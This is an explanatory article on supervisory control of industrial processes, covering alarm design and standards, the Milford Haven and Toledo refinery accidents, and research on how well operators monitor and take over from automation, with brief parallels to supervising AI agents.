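# Supervising automated industrial processes: operators, alarm design and what carries over to AI agents

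## What a control-room operator supervises, and what an alarm is

In refineries, power stations, pipelines and water networks, computers make nearly all the routine adjustments that keep the process running. A few control-room operators watch the process on screens, give the computers new instructions when plans or conditions change, and take over when something goes wrong. Engineers call this work supervisory control. Much of its design concerns alarms, because one operator may be responsible for thousands of measurements and cannot watch them all. People who delegate work to AI agents (AI models that carry out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands, with little or no human input between actions) now have a similar job, but people who work with control rooms have had several decades longer to learn how it goes wrong.

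### From one control loop to a control room

A drum, for example, is a closed steel vessel that receives liquid from upstream equipment and empties through a pipe at the bottom. The liquid level has to stay near the middle. If the drum overfills, liquid spills into pipework meant for gas, and if it empties, the pump below it runs dry.

A sensor measures the level and sends the reading to a controller, which compares it with the setpoint, the target level. Suppose the setpoint is 50% and the outlet valve normally sits 40% open. The simplest controller moves the valve in proportion to the error. With a gain of 2, if the level rises to 55% (an error of 5 points), the controller opens the valve by a further 10 points, to 50%. Liquid then leaves faster, the level drops, and the controller eases the valve back as the error shrinks. Most real controllers add a term that keeps moving the valve as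 long as any error remains, so that the level returns to exactly 50% even if the inflow has changed permanently. The sensor, controller and valve form a control loop, because each valve movement changes the level, which determines the next movement.

A refinery has many such loops. A distributed control system (DCS) is the set of networked computers that runs the loops of a single plant and feeds its control room. Operations spread over many remote sites, such as pipelines, usually use SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). Controllers at each pumping station run the local loops, while a central system collects their readings and sends them commands over long-distance links. If a link fails, the local controllers generally carry on with the last command they received, but operators in the control room can no longer monitor the site or change anything there. DCS and SCADA systems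 have become more alike over time. The International Society of Automation (ISA), the main American standards body in this field, announced the first part of a SCADA standard only in February 2026. Processing Magazine's *ISA announces publication of new standard for SCADA systems* (2026) lists water utilities, pipelines, power grids and mines among the standard's users.

The operator monitors all this on a set of screens, which show diagrams of the pipes and vessels with live readings, graphs of recent readings and a list of current alarms. There the operator can also change the drum's setpoint, or switch its controller to manual and position the valve directly.

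A safety trip is an automatic shutdown, separate from the control system, with its own sensor, logic and valve. On the drum, it might shut off the inflow at 95%. Without this separation, a single fault could defeat both control and protection. If the control loop's sensor sticks at 50%, for example, the reading will stay steady while the drum fills, and the controller won't correct the level. Engineers call the equipment behind such trips a safety instrumented system. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, from Britain's safety regulator, HSE, lists one standard for these systems and another for alarm systems.

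### The supervisor's five tasks

The standard account of the operator's job comes from Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) explains that the term "supervisory control" rests on an analogy with managing people. A manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. In the strict sense, supervisory control means that a person sets the starting conditions for a computer, adjusts it now and then and receives information from it, while the computer closes the control loop. The computer can therefore respond to new information under a blanket authorization, without the person approving each action. The drum meets this strict definition. A looser definition also includes computers that only condense data for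 display or expand a short command into detailed steps.

Sheridan and Hennessy divide the supervisor's work into a cycle of five activities. On the drum it might run as follows:

- **Plan.** The refinery intends to raise throughput overnight, and the operator decides to lower the drum's level beforehand to leave room for surges.
- **Instruct.** The operator enters a new setpoint of 45%.
- **Monitor.** The operator watches the level settle and makes small corrections to the setpoint.
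- **Intervene.** The outlet valve sticks, so the operator takes the loop out of automatic and drains the drum by another route.
- **Learn.** The operator notes that the valve sticks at high flow, and plans the next increase differently.

The steps feed back into one another at different speeds. Monitoring and adjusting alternate within moments, an intervention sends the operator back to instructing after a longer interval, and lessons reach planning only slowly. Sheridan and Hennessy also mark which of the five activities are relevant in each of four plant conditions: starting or stopping, running normally, coping with a fault, and standing idle for maintenance. They mark only monitoring as relevant to all four.

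How much the operator has to do depends on the process. In the nuclear plants of the time, Sheridan and Hennessy report, electronics triggered the main safeguards, such as high-pressure coolant injection, in extreme conditions. Operators then had to take the follow-up actions, and they had to manage less threatening failures by themselves. The work is divided similarly for the drum, where the control loop handles ordinary disturbances and the trip handles extreme ones. The operator handles problems that are too unusual for the loop but not yet severe enough for the trip, which nobody has managed to write rules for in advance.

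In *Automation*, Sheridan later added a sixth function, diagnosing problems, between monitoring and intervening. This addition is useful for alarms because an operator can notice that the drum is too full without knowing why. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) used the original five stages as the starting point for *The Work Behind Delegation*, a study of how software developers supervise AI coding agents.

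### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe where a person stands in relation to an automatic system, and the drum can illustrate each.

With a human *in* the loop, the system waits for a person's decision before it acts. The controller would calculate that the valve should open from 40% to 50%, display the proposal, and move the valve only after the operator confirmed. Nobody would run a level loop like this, because the valve needs frequent small movements and confirming them would take all of the operator's time. The arrangement suits less frequent, more consequential steps, such as starting a large pump.

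With a human *on* the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches. The drum normally runs this way. The phrase usually means that a human could intervene but does not have to (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, *Humanwashing*, 2026).

"Out of the loop" has two senses, which writers often confuse. It can mean that no person stands between measurement and action, as when the safety trip shuts off the inflow. It can also mean that a person who is supposed to be supervising has lost track of what the process is doing, even if they have full authority to intervene. Suppose a filter in the drum's outlet pipe clogs slowly over a shift. The controller compensates by opening the valve to 60%, then 75%, then 90%, so the level stays at 50%. An operator who looks only at the level sees no problem. Once the valve is fully open, the controller can't compensate any further and the level starts to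 climb. The operator then has minutes to understand a problem that took hours to develop.

Wilson and colleagues trace this ambiguity to a confusion between a control loop, which carries commands back to the equipment, and an information loop, which only keeps someone informed. They argue that "human in the loop" has become a reassuring label for AI decision systems that have no such return path and in which the person may have no effect on the outcome. Their criticism is fair for a system that screens loan applications, for example, but weaker for a drum, where the loop is physical. Wilson and colleagues themselves treat Sheridan's early diagram as a real case of a human in the loop. The phrases are still useful as long as the writer makes clear whether the person has to approve an action, can stop it, or only hears about it.

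### What counts as an alarm

ISA-18.2, the American standard for alarm systems, defines an alarm narrowly, as a sound or visual signal that draws the operator's attention to an equipment malfunction, a process deviation or another abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021) quotes this wording. Siemens' *Alarm Management* (2010) gives an older version, which ended with "requiring a response".

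*Alarm Management*, by the engineering consultancy exida, points out that each part of the definition excludes something. A limit that only starts a control action or writes a log entry is not an alarm, because it doesn't indicate anything to anyone. A message meant for a maintenance technician or a manager is not an alarm, because it isn't addressed to the operator. A normal condition, such as a closed valve, is not an alarm even if the screen displays it prominently.

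On the drum, "outlet pump running" is a status message, which describes the equipment and requires no action. "Setpoint changed from 50% to 45% at 02:14" is a logged event, which the system keeps so that people can later reconstruct what happened. "Drum level high, 80%" is an alarm, because the drum will keep filling unless the operator acts. The same fact can belong in different categories depending on the circumstances. "Pump stopped" is status if the operator has just stopped the pump on purpose, but an alarm if the pump has failed while liquid is flowing in. EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), a guide from an association of companies that run industrial plants, makes finer distinctions, with separate headings for alerts, events and prompts.

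The operator's response to an alarm does not have to be a repair. Richard Slaugenhaupt, in an article for ISA, gives the example of a pressure sensor whose electronics are starting to fail. Operators will not fix the sensor themselves, but if its reading is critical, a control-room alarm is justified because they can bring in a backup or compensate for the missing information while someone replaces the sensor.

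"Timely" implies a time limit. If the drum's level is climbing by one point a minute, an alarm at 80% leaves fifteen minutes before the trip at 95%, but at five points a minute it leaves only three. In that time the operator has to notice the alarm, find the cause and act, and the level has to stop rising.

An alarm passes through a series of states, which the international standard, IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), labels normal, unacknowledged, acknowledged and return-to-normal. When the drum's level crosses 80%, a horn sounds and a line on the alarm list begins to flash. The operator presses a key to acknowledge the alarm, which stops the horn and turns the flashing line steady. This shows only that somebody has noticed the alarm. The drum is still filling, and a row of acknowledged alarms can make it look as if the problems have been dealt with. The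 operator then finds the clogged filter and opens a bypass around it, and the level falls. The alarm clears once the level drops slightly below the limit, say to 78%, and the log records the time of each step. If the level falls back before anyone acknowledges the alarm, many systems keep the line on the list until the operator does, since a brief excursion may be the first sign of a longer one.

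### Why there are so many of them

Older control rooms displayed alarms on wall panels, as rows of small labelled windows with a lamp behind each. A new alarm needed a free window, cable and somebody's time to connect it. When the panel was full, an engineer who wanted to add an alarm often had to remove another. Slaugenhaupt describes this system as largely self-regulating, because an alarm cost enough that adding one required a compelling reason.

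Computer control removed that constraint. From the 1980s onwards, an engineer could create an alarm by typing in a limit and switching it on. The drum's one level sensor can now carry alarms for high, very high, low and very low level, another for a level that changes too fast, and another for a lost signal. Six alarms on each of a thousand measurements make six thousand, all of which can be set up without anyone asking what the operator would do about them. Some installers set limits at 20% and 80% of each instrument's range out of habit. Accident reviews and hazard studies tended to add alarms, and there was little pressure to remove any. More recently, Slaugenhaupt notes, instruments that diagnose their own faults have become another source of alarms, and one plant may have hundreds or thousands of these instruments.

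The move to screens increased the number of alarms further. An operator could take in a whole wall panel at a glance, and its layout usually followed the flow of the process, so a cluster of lit windows showed roughly where the trouble was. A monitor shows one page at a time, so engineers began to use alarms to send operators to pages they were not looking at. The surplus is an irritation on a quiet day, but when one fault spreads through connected equipment, it produces an alarm flood, in which alarms arrive faster than the operator can handle them. Engineers commonly define a flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes.

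Slaugenhaupt does not conclude that fewer alarms are always better. Some of the new diagnostic signals give the earliest warning of a fault that will later set off a dozen other alarms, and deleting them to reduce the alarm count would remove that warning. The alarms an operator needs depend on what the plant is doing at the time.

### The guidance

Three related documents set out how to design and manage alarm systems. The oldest, EEMUA 191, is a guide first published in 1999. Its fourth edition appeared in November 2024, with new material on remote sites and with terminology that, according to PWE's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024), now matches the formal standards. ISA-18.2 followed in 2009, and the International Electrotechnical Commission adapted it in 2014 as an international standard, IEC 62682. ISA then used the IEC version as the starting point for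 its revised edition, *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016), and has since reported that its committee was beginning work on a further revision. IEC published the current second edition of IEC 62682 in December 2022. According to Slaugenhaupt, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration and the Chemical Safety Board are among the bodies that use ISA-18.2 as a benchmark when they investigate accidents.

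## Two refinery accidents in which alarms overwhelmed the operators

Any harm from an alarm flood comes from what operators overlook or misjudge during it, which is hard to establish afterwards. Investigators tried to establish it after two refinery accidents. The first happened in 1994 at Milford Haven in Wales, five years before the first edition of the EEMUA guide. The second happened in 2022 near Toledo, Ohio, when the industry had had an alarm standard for over a decade and the company running the refinery had its own alarm guidance.

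### Milford Haven, 24 July 1994

On a Sunday morning, a severe electrical storm disturbed several units at the Texaco refinery. Lightning started a fire at the crude distillation unit, which supplied a group of units belonging to the Pembroke Cracking Company. During the morning, operators shut down all of those units except a catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. The explosion happened about five hours later. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* attributes it to failures in management, equipment and control systems during the disturbance, rather than directly to the lightning.

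A faulty valve had shut off the outlet of a process vessel in the cracker, but the control system showed the valve as open. Pumps kept sending flammable liquid into the vessel for hours. The operators had no display comparing what entered the unit with what left it. Such a display would have shown a growing gap between the two, even though the valve indicator was wrong.

Once the vessel was full, the liquid could escape only through the pressure relief system, which led to the flare, a stack that burns off surplus gas. Liquid normally settles out in a knock-out drum so that only gas reaches the flare. The designers of this flare system had not allowed for a continuous stream of liquid. The drum filled, liquid entered its outlet pipe, and the pipe failed. About 20 tonnes of liquid and vapour escaped, reached an ignition source about 110 metres away and exploded. The blast also disabled the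 flare system, so the safest course was to let the fires burn, and they lasted until Tuesday evening.

Pumps originally emptied the drum automatically and could do so in under 30 minutes. After an earlier modification, fast emptying required someone to intervene manually, and without that the drum took more than 15 hours to empty. The modification also meant that when the drum's high-level alarm sounded, operators had to start the fast emptying themselves, whereas previously the pumps would already have been emptying the drum. HSE's list of technical failures includes a plant modification made without any assessment of its potential consequences.

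The drum alarm came at 12:56 p.m., about 25 minutes before the explosion, and there is no evidence that anyone saw it. Alarms were arriving every two to three seconds, and one surviving log shows 275 in the last 10.7 minutes. Newer entries had overwritten the logs closest to the fault, so it is unclear whether somebody noticed the drum alarm but had no time to act on it.

The alarm priorities can't have helped the operators much. The plant had about 2,040 configured alarms, and 87% of those in the control system were high priority. If the alarms in that last log had the same mix, about 240 of the 275 would have been high priority.

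### Toledo, 20 September 2022

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) traces the second accident to a small valve adjustment about 24 hours earlier. BP operated the refinery. One control-room operator normally ran a console covering a crude distillation tower, several connected units and a flare. Outside operators worked among the equipment and kept in touch by radio.

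At about 7:10 p.m. on 19 September, a control-room operator partly closed a water valve on the drum that collects liquid from the top of the crude tower. The drum separates water from naphtha, a light, flammable liquid used in making gasoline. During maintenance that summer, the refinery had replaced the instrument that measured the water level. Nobody had told the operators that water would now spill into the naphtha at a reading of 69%, instead of 100% as with the old instrument. The reading climbed to 69% and stayed there, as it would if the level were well controlled.

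The water travelled downstream with the naphtha and upset one unit after another. By morning the pressure had opened two relief valves on a bank of heat exchangers. One valve shook its pipework so violently that a small drain pipe broke off at 8:12 a.m. and about 29 tonnes of naphtha leaked out. Operators outside drenched the leak with water, and it did not ignite. The refinery shut down the hydrotreater, which normally took most of the naphtha, and bypassed the coker gas plant, but the crude tower kept running.

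Its naphtha could now leave only through a storage line whose valve could not carry the flow during an upset. The tower exceeded its pressure limits 11 times that day, and its high-pressure alarm stayed active for about eight hours. In mid-afternoon, managers and engineers met to discuss shutting the tower down or circulating the oil already in it without fresh feed, and decided against both. One participant summarized the meeting in an email but never sent it, and the investigators found no sign that the night shift learned what the group had agreed.

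Two operators shared the console that night, one who had worked alone in the control room for less than a month and one with six years' experience who had come in to help. To make less naphtha, one of them cut off the light crude oil, about a third of the feed, between 4:56 and 5:10 p.m. The sudden change overheated the tower and sent a surge of vapour into the overhead drum, where it condensed and raised the level from 65% to 89% in under two minutes. If the drum overfilled, liquid could reach a compressor and trip it, so at 5:41 an operator opened the valve to the coker gas plant, intending to store the naphtha there.

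But an open bypass line, intended for gas, still connected the gas plant's absorber tower to the fuel gas mix drum, which supplies the refinery's furnaces and boilers. The night shift also did not know that the day shift had closed the outlet at the bottom of the tower. The tower filled, and at about 6:09 naphtha began to pour through the bypass into the mix drum.

The mix drum's high-level alarm sounded at 6:10. Six or seven minutes later a control-room operator radioed the outside crew to check the level and then told them to drain the drum as fast as they could. By 6:20 naphtha had reached the first furnace. At 6:27 the coordinator in the control room ordered the whole refinery to shut down.

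Two brothers, outside operator Ben Morrissey and trainee Max Morrissey, stayed at the drum to finish draining it. They may have believed, as their colleagues did, that the liquid was the non-flammable mixture of water and amine (a gas-treating chemical) that usually collected there. One of the valves they opened disturbed a level gauge, which dropped to zero although the drum was still full. They then removed a flange from a maintenance valve, releasing naphtha onto the ground. At 6:39 a nearby gas detector measured enough vapour for it to ignite. The detector's horn sounded locally, but a configuration error had disabled its alarm in the control room. The cloud ignited at 6:46, and both men died of their burns. The valve to the gas plant stayed open until 7:04.

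### The alarms at the Toledo console

Between 6:50 a.m. and 6:49 p.m. the console recorded 3,712 alarms, or one every 12 seconds on average. Only two ten-minute periods between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. had fewer than ten alarms. On the night shift before the fire, the count ranged from 24 to 281 per ten minutes. That peak was slightly higher than the rate in the surviving Milford Haven log.

Many of these alarms were repeats. In the 75 minutes before the fire, 203 alarm points produced 765 alarms, nearly half of them from six points. The most frequent alarm sounded 22 times in one minute at 6:30. It signalled high flow from the coker gas plant, the source of the naphtha, to the fuel gas mix drum. Normally only gas passed through that meter. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on the alarm. Simple settings such as deadbands and on-delays would have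 removed many of the repeats. The refinery already used other techniques, including priorities and shelving.

Those techniques had mixed results. The mix drum's alarm was colour-coded as high priority, yet an operator did not call the outside crew until just after a second alarm had signalled an even higher level. The console had produced 55 alarms in the meantime. One operator remembered "feeling very overwhelmed", with almost everything in manual control and alarms still coming in. Shelving removed useful information. As the absorber tower filled, an operator shelved its two high-level alarms, perhaps because someone filling a tower on purpose expects its level to be high. The alarms disappeared from the active list shortly before the tower overflowed.

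BP's own guidance warned that the heaviest alarm load usually follows a major upset, when the operator is already under stress. It classed more than 50 alarms in any ten minutes as "challenging", the worst of its performance categories. The Toledo console exceeded that rate for a total of four hours on the day of the fire.

The routine statistics showed little sign of this. In January and February 2022 the console averaged about five alarms an hour, which met BP's target. The average was 9.5 on 19 September and 254.5 on 20 September. ISA-18.2 recommends that a system spend less than about 1% of its time in flood, measured over at least 30 days. The investigators point out that 1% of a month is about seven hours, all of which could fall on one operator's shift.

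### What the refinery left to its operators

Nothing at Toledo automatically stopped the naphtha when the absorber tower was full. An early design for the gas plant included a control to close the feed valve when the liquid level was high, but the design team appears to have deleted it in 2016. A project note described the control as "good design" but the tower's relief valves as sufficient. Relief valves can keep a tower from bursting, but they don't stop liquid from leaving through an open gas line, a route the early hazard studies did not cover.

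The refinery had come close to the same accident in November 2019. After a loss of steam, an operator opened the same valve to relieve the same overhead drum, and naphtha reached the mix drum through the same bypass, but operators cut back the flow before it got to the furnaces. The refinery's investigators asked a series of "why" questions, which led them to a blockage in a neighbouring tower. They recommended two actions, both to deal with the blockage, and did nothing lasting about the overflow.

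They also missed a clue in the mix drum's two level gauges. One read 100%. The other read about 65% because it inferred the level from the liquid's weight and was calibrated for amine solution, which is heavier than naphtha. The difference showed that the drum held the wrong liquid. The same thing happened in 2022. In this one respect the operators had too few alarms, and the refinery has since added one that sounds when the gauges differ by more than ten percentage points.

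The refinery relied partly on alarms and the operators' response to them to protect against an overflow into the mix drum, but it had no written instructions for dealing with a high level in that drum. Draining vessels was routine. A control-room operator said of radioing for help with a high level, "you'll see the level go away, and you'll know they helped you". With that habit, a crew can easily remove liquid without anyone asking where it came from. A 2019 hazard study had considered what would happen if nobody drained the drum, but only for the non-flammable solution. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board quotes the safety engineer Nancy Leveson on a contradiction in this kind of planning, in which risk assessments assume that operators will respond correctly, but after an accident people blame the operators for not having done so.

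The refinery has since installed an automatic drain on the mix drum and limited how far the feed valve to the gas plant can open. It has also written a procedure for when to stop the crude tower. The investigators estimated that following it would have taken the tower out of normal operation before noon on the day of the fire, nearly seven hours before the explosion.

### How much the alarms explain

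The accidents followed a similar course. A disturbance shut down part of each plant, and staff kept the rest running even though liquid had fewer places to go. Liquid then filled a vessel with a closed outlet, escaped into a gas system and collected in a drum that could not empty fast enough. Neither control room had a display that compared flow in with flow out. BP had particular reason to know about this gap because the U.S. Chemical Safety Board had recommended such a display after an overfilled tower led to an explosion that killed 15 people at the company's Texas City refinery in 2005.

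The operators at Milford Haven apparently never saw the last warning, while those at Toledo saw it with about half an hour to spare but did the wrong thing. Naphtha was flowing towards the mix drum at about 18,700 barrels a day, and the drain to the flare system could remove only about 9,800. Giving the same order at 6:10 would only have got the outside crew to the drum a few minutes earlier. Someone had to connect the rising level with the valve opened at 5:41 and shut off the source.

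The alarm flood probably did the most harm there, by taking up the time and attention the operators needed for diagnosis. The investigators conclude only that less overloaded operators "might have" found the source. In the 2019 near miss, operators dealt with such an overflow in time. But in 2022 the absorber tower's bottom outlet was closed, which made the overflow faster, and one of the two operators was new to the job. Because of these differences, we can't tell how much the alarms contributed to the different outcome.

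A high alarm count before an accident is also weak evidence that the alarms contributed to it, since an unstable plant produces both alarms and accidents. At Milford Haven, the alarms did not cause the valve to close or the drum to empty more slowly. HSE also lists inadequate maintenance and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down as factors. At Toledo, the alarms did not cause the misleading water level or the lack of an automatic shut-off. That shut-off would have stopped the naphtha even if the operators had missed every alarm, while fewer alarms would only have improved their chances of stopping it themselves.

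An alarm flood that lasts for hours is still useful as a sign that the plant is in a state its controls can't handle. One Toledo operator thought the evening's trouble was a "normal upset" that the crew could get under control. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board recommended that the refinery train employees to use their authority to stop unsafe work, especially in abnormal situations such as alarm floods. It also asked for overfill protection that does not depend solely on people, and asked ISA to add targets for individual alarm floods to its standard.

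The U.S. Chemical Safety Board also recommended that the refinery stop judging its alarm system by a monthly average alone, and has since closed that recommendation. The refinery's new owner, Ohio Refining Company, now analyses alarm floods daily as well as monthly. It also lists every console that exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes, and staff review each entry and decide what to fix.

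## How well people monitor automation

The operators at Milford Haven and Toledo had far too much to attend to, but on an ordinary shift control-room operators are more likely to have too little. Even the Toledo console was quiet in the winter before the fire, when its operator supervised a process that mostly ran itself. The designer of such a job has to decide how much to rely on the operator to notice when the automation goes wrong and to take over.

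### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account of the problem is *Ironies of Automation*, a five-page paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers who think operators are unreliable try to remove them from the system, but can do so only for tasks that the designers know how to automate. The operator keeps the remaining tasks. Nobody chose these tasks to suit a person or to fit together, and often nobody has considered what help the operator would need with them. Designers' own mistakes can also become a major source of operating problems.

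The tasks left to operators tend to be difficult, and automation takes away the practice they require. Bainbridge cites studies of operators moving a process to a new level. Experienced operators did it smoothly, with as few actions as possible, while inexperienced ones made the process swing back and forth around the target. Such skills fade without use, so a former expert who has spent years monitoring may control the process like a beginner. On the drum, such an operator might open the outlet valve too far, see the level plunge, and then close the valve too far. It is then hard to tell whether a fault or the operator's own handling is making the level swing. Operators usually take over because something is already wrong, so they need more skill and a lighter workload than average.

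Operators' knowledge of the process also fades. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, which classroom teaching can't replace. Bainbridge mentioned a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have that experience.

An operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the process, including what it is likely to do next, and this picture takes time to form. Operators of manually controlled plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to step in suddenly must act on whatever they can gather in the first moments.

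A company might therefore give up on manual takeover and ask the operator only to check that the automation is working. Bainbridge thought this was no easier and called it "an impossible task". The company installed the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more variables into account, so the operator can't verify its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. It's unclear why human judgement should be good enough for that if it was too poor to make the decisions in the first place.

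That argument is weaker when results are easy to judge. An operator can see that a drum is nearly full without reproducing the controller's calculations. The argument applies better to a batch process, in which temperatures and pressures have to follow a particular path over several hours. Operators of such a process need special training, or a display of what the values should be, even to recognize a wrong one.

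Bainbridge also wrote that monitoring can be very boring yet carry great responsibility, with no chance for operators to build the skills they need to handle it. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

Most of this is reasoning supported by other people's studies, many of them small. Researchers have since tested the claims about monitoring automation and taking over from it more than the others.

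### Watching for rare faults

In a vigilance study, a person watches for rare signals. Bainbridge concluded from Norman Mackworth's 1950 work that even highly motivated people can keep their visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Researchers have since observed a similar decline in attention among people driving semi-automated trains, detecting computer intrusions and controlling industrial processes.

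Bainbridge concluded that an automatic system with an audible alarm should monitor for unlikely faults. But somebody then has to notice when the alarm system fails, and operators won't check it closely if it has worked well for a long time. An older remedy was to make operators log readings at regular intervals, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

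People also miss failures because they are busy with something else. In an experiment that Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported in 1993, people monitored automation whose reliability either stayed constant or varied over time. After about 20 minutes under automatic control, they were substantially worse at detecting failures of the constant system than of the variable one. But when monitoring was their only task, they detected failures of both systems very efficiently.

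Someone with several tasks has to neglect something, and a system that has behaved consistently is a reasonable choice, though the researchers' term for the effect, "complacency", makes it sound like carelessness. However, the same reasoning leads people to check least often on automation that has given them no recent reason for doubt. Making the automation less predictable would be a poor remedy. Bainbridge had already warned that operators will stop trusting a system if designers artificially raise its failure rate to keep them alert.

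In a 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. They also examined automation bias, in which people rely too heavily on a decision aid and can miss problems it doesn't flag or follow its advice when it is wrong. According to the review, this bias affects teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions can prevent it. Training can keep an operator's skills from fading, as Bainbridge wanted, but a designer shouldn't count on it to keep the operator watching.

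If people detect automation failures efficiently in a laboratory, that is weak evidence that operators will do so in a control room. Most experiments present several failures in one session, and people are generally better at detecting later failures than the first. In a plant where the automation fails once in several years, nearly every failure is the first that the operator on duty has encountered.

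How much people's attention drifts depends on the setting. For cars, conflicting results led Vasta and Biondi (2025) to undertake a meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*. Some earlier studies had found that drivers looked away from the road much more often when the automation was on. Some had found workload less than ideal under partial automation, while others had found it similar to manual driving.

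### Taking over when the automation fails

A person who notices that automation has failed must then do the work it was doing. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris wrote about the difficulty of taking over in 1995 as the "out-of-the-loop performance problem". In their results, intermediate levels of automation left people better able to understand the situation and return to manual control.

Other experiments found different patterns, so in 2014 a group led by the psychologist Linda Onnasch combined 18 of them in a meta-analysis. As Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues explain in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), the group was testing the "lumberjack effect", the idea that the more a system does for people, the better they should perform while it works and the worse when it fails. The name comes from the saying that taller trees fall harder.

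"DOA" stands for degree of automation. A system can collect information, interpret it, choose an action or carry the action out. If the drum's outlet filter is clogging, for instance, the system might plot the valve's position, diagnose a blockage, recommend opening the bypass, or open it. Automating the later steps counts as a higher degree of automation, as does giving the system more authority within a step.

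The 18 experiments measured very different things, from the time taken to identify a fault to the accuracy of a decision. Onnasch's group therefore ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by results, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A score of +1 means they agree perfectly, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The average was +0.51 for routine performance (16 experiments) and −0.34 for performance after the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand (nine experiments). People also tended to report a lower workload with more automation, but this trend was weaker.

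The results behind these averages varied widely. Eleven experiments measured situation awareness (how well people understood what the system was doing). Five found that it fell with more automation, four found no effect and two found that it rose. The rankings were also based only on whether differences were statistically significant, so the scores indicate how consistent a trend was, not how much harm a failure did.

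The trade-off was steeper in six experiments that compared automation which only helps people understand a situation with automation which also helps choose or carry out the action. The average was +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 for taking over, but the second figure appears to come from only two of the six experiments, so it is weak evidence. A plausible reason for the pattern, though, is that operators have to think about the state of the process to choose an action, but can accept somebody else's choice without doing so. Onnasch's group recommended that people keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions where taking over matters. They found no degree of automation below which the benefits came without drawbacks.

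### The objection from nuclear simulators

Most of those experiments used students as participants. Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, doubted that the results would carry over to professionals in a realistic control room. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), they re-examined four studies conducted in nuclear simulators.

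In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to 50% reactor power, and operators unfamiliar with this kind of automation helped when something failed. Jamieson and Skraaning searched the results for moments when operators had fallen out of the loop. They found 17 probable cases, and 127 in which the operators seemed to be in the loop. After plant experts looked closely at the 17 cases, they concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent.

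A 1998 study raised doubts about the concept of a degree of automation. Three experts had classified six realistic scenarios by how automated they were. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to reproduce the classification from records of what the automatic devices and the operators had done. They counted actions, added up durations and combined these measures in various ways, and found that they could justify almost any classification by choosing the right formula. A plant's controllers, interlocks, trips and automatic sequences all work at once, and the plant may have no single degree of automation that a designer could raise or lower.

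The other two studies, both from 2002, varied how much of a written procedure a computer carried out. In the first, more automation made routine work more efficient, as the meta-analysis would predict, but had no effect on awareness, workload or the response to failures. However, most of the participants were engineers, and all worked alone. The second study used licensed operators working in crews. It became the main evidence in the dispute when Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) published it in full in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*.

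Each crew tested a reactor's pressure relief system, in which one valve stuck open. The same valve caused trouble again during a later disturbance and after the reactor shut down. Each time, the operators were supposed to isolate it by closing a second valve. The crews did this under four degrees of automation, the lowest being manual procedures. With more automation, they handled the stuck valve no worse, their workload did not change, and their measured situation awareness rose.

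Wickens and colleagues objected that this experiment did not properly test the lumberjack effect, which concerns what happens when the automation itself fails. In the experiment, a valve in the plant failed while the computerized procedures kept working. A system that helps people manage faults could well improve their performance during a fault. They also objected to measuring awareness by asking operators afterwards to rate how important various process readings had been. An operator may know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. The experiment had no measure of routine performance to compare with the response to failure, and with only eight crews it might have missed a real effect.

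Jamieson and Skraaning held to their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall* (2020). They added data from two more scenarios to answer the point about numbers. This gave the analysis considerably more statistical power, but they still found no effect on response time or task performance. They have since argued that automation in real plants and aircraft often goes wrong because of the equipment and sensors it depends on, while its own software runs as designed. For example, a stuck valve can prevent an automatic procedure from continuing.

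That is a good answer for one kind of failure, but the experiment does not show what licensed crews would do if the procedure system recommended a wrong step, which is where the laboratory results are most worrying. Earlier work with professionals doesn't settle this either. Jamieson and Skraaning judged that four experiments in the meta-analysis had relatively realistic settings. Only two of these measured how people took over after a failure, and neither found an effect of more automation.

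The crews' ratings also provide some evidence. Crews reported worse cooperation with the automation, and more difficulty staying in the loop, as the degree of automation increased. Jamieson and Skraaning treat these ratings cautiously because the operators may simply have disliked an unfamiliar system. Wickens and colleagues think the ratings deserve more weight because they bear most directly on the question. The ratings could also be an early sign of a problem that skilled crews worked around during the experiment.

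### Monitoring in a working control room

Participants in vigilance experiments wait for a signal on a display that someone else has set up. In 2000, Randall Mumaw and colleagues reported from a field study that operators in nuclear control rooms monitored more actively. The operators looked for information and adjusted displays and alarms to suit what they were doing. For example, an operator deliberately draining a drum to 30% might set a temporary alarm at 32% as a reminder to get ready to close the valve.

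These observations are compatible with the vigilance results. Operators who are looking for something specific have a reason to keep checking, and they can set up the equipment to remind them. But this helps only with what they have thought to look for. Bainbridge noted that even operators in manual control, who notice abnormal behaviour in the readings they are using, may be poor at noticing changes in other readings. The observations also describe how skilled operators monitor, but don't measure how often they miss a rare fault.

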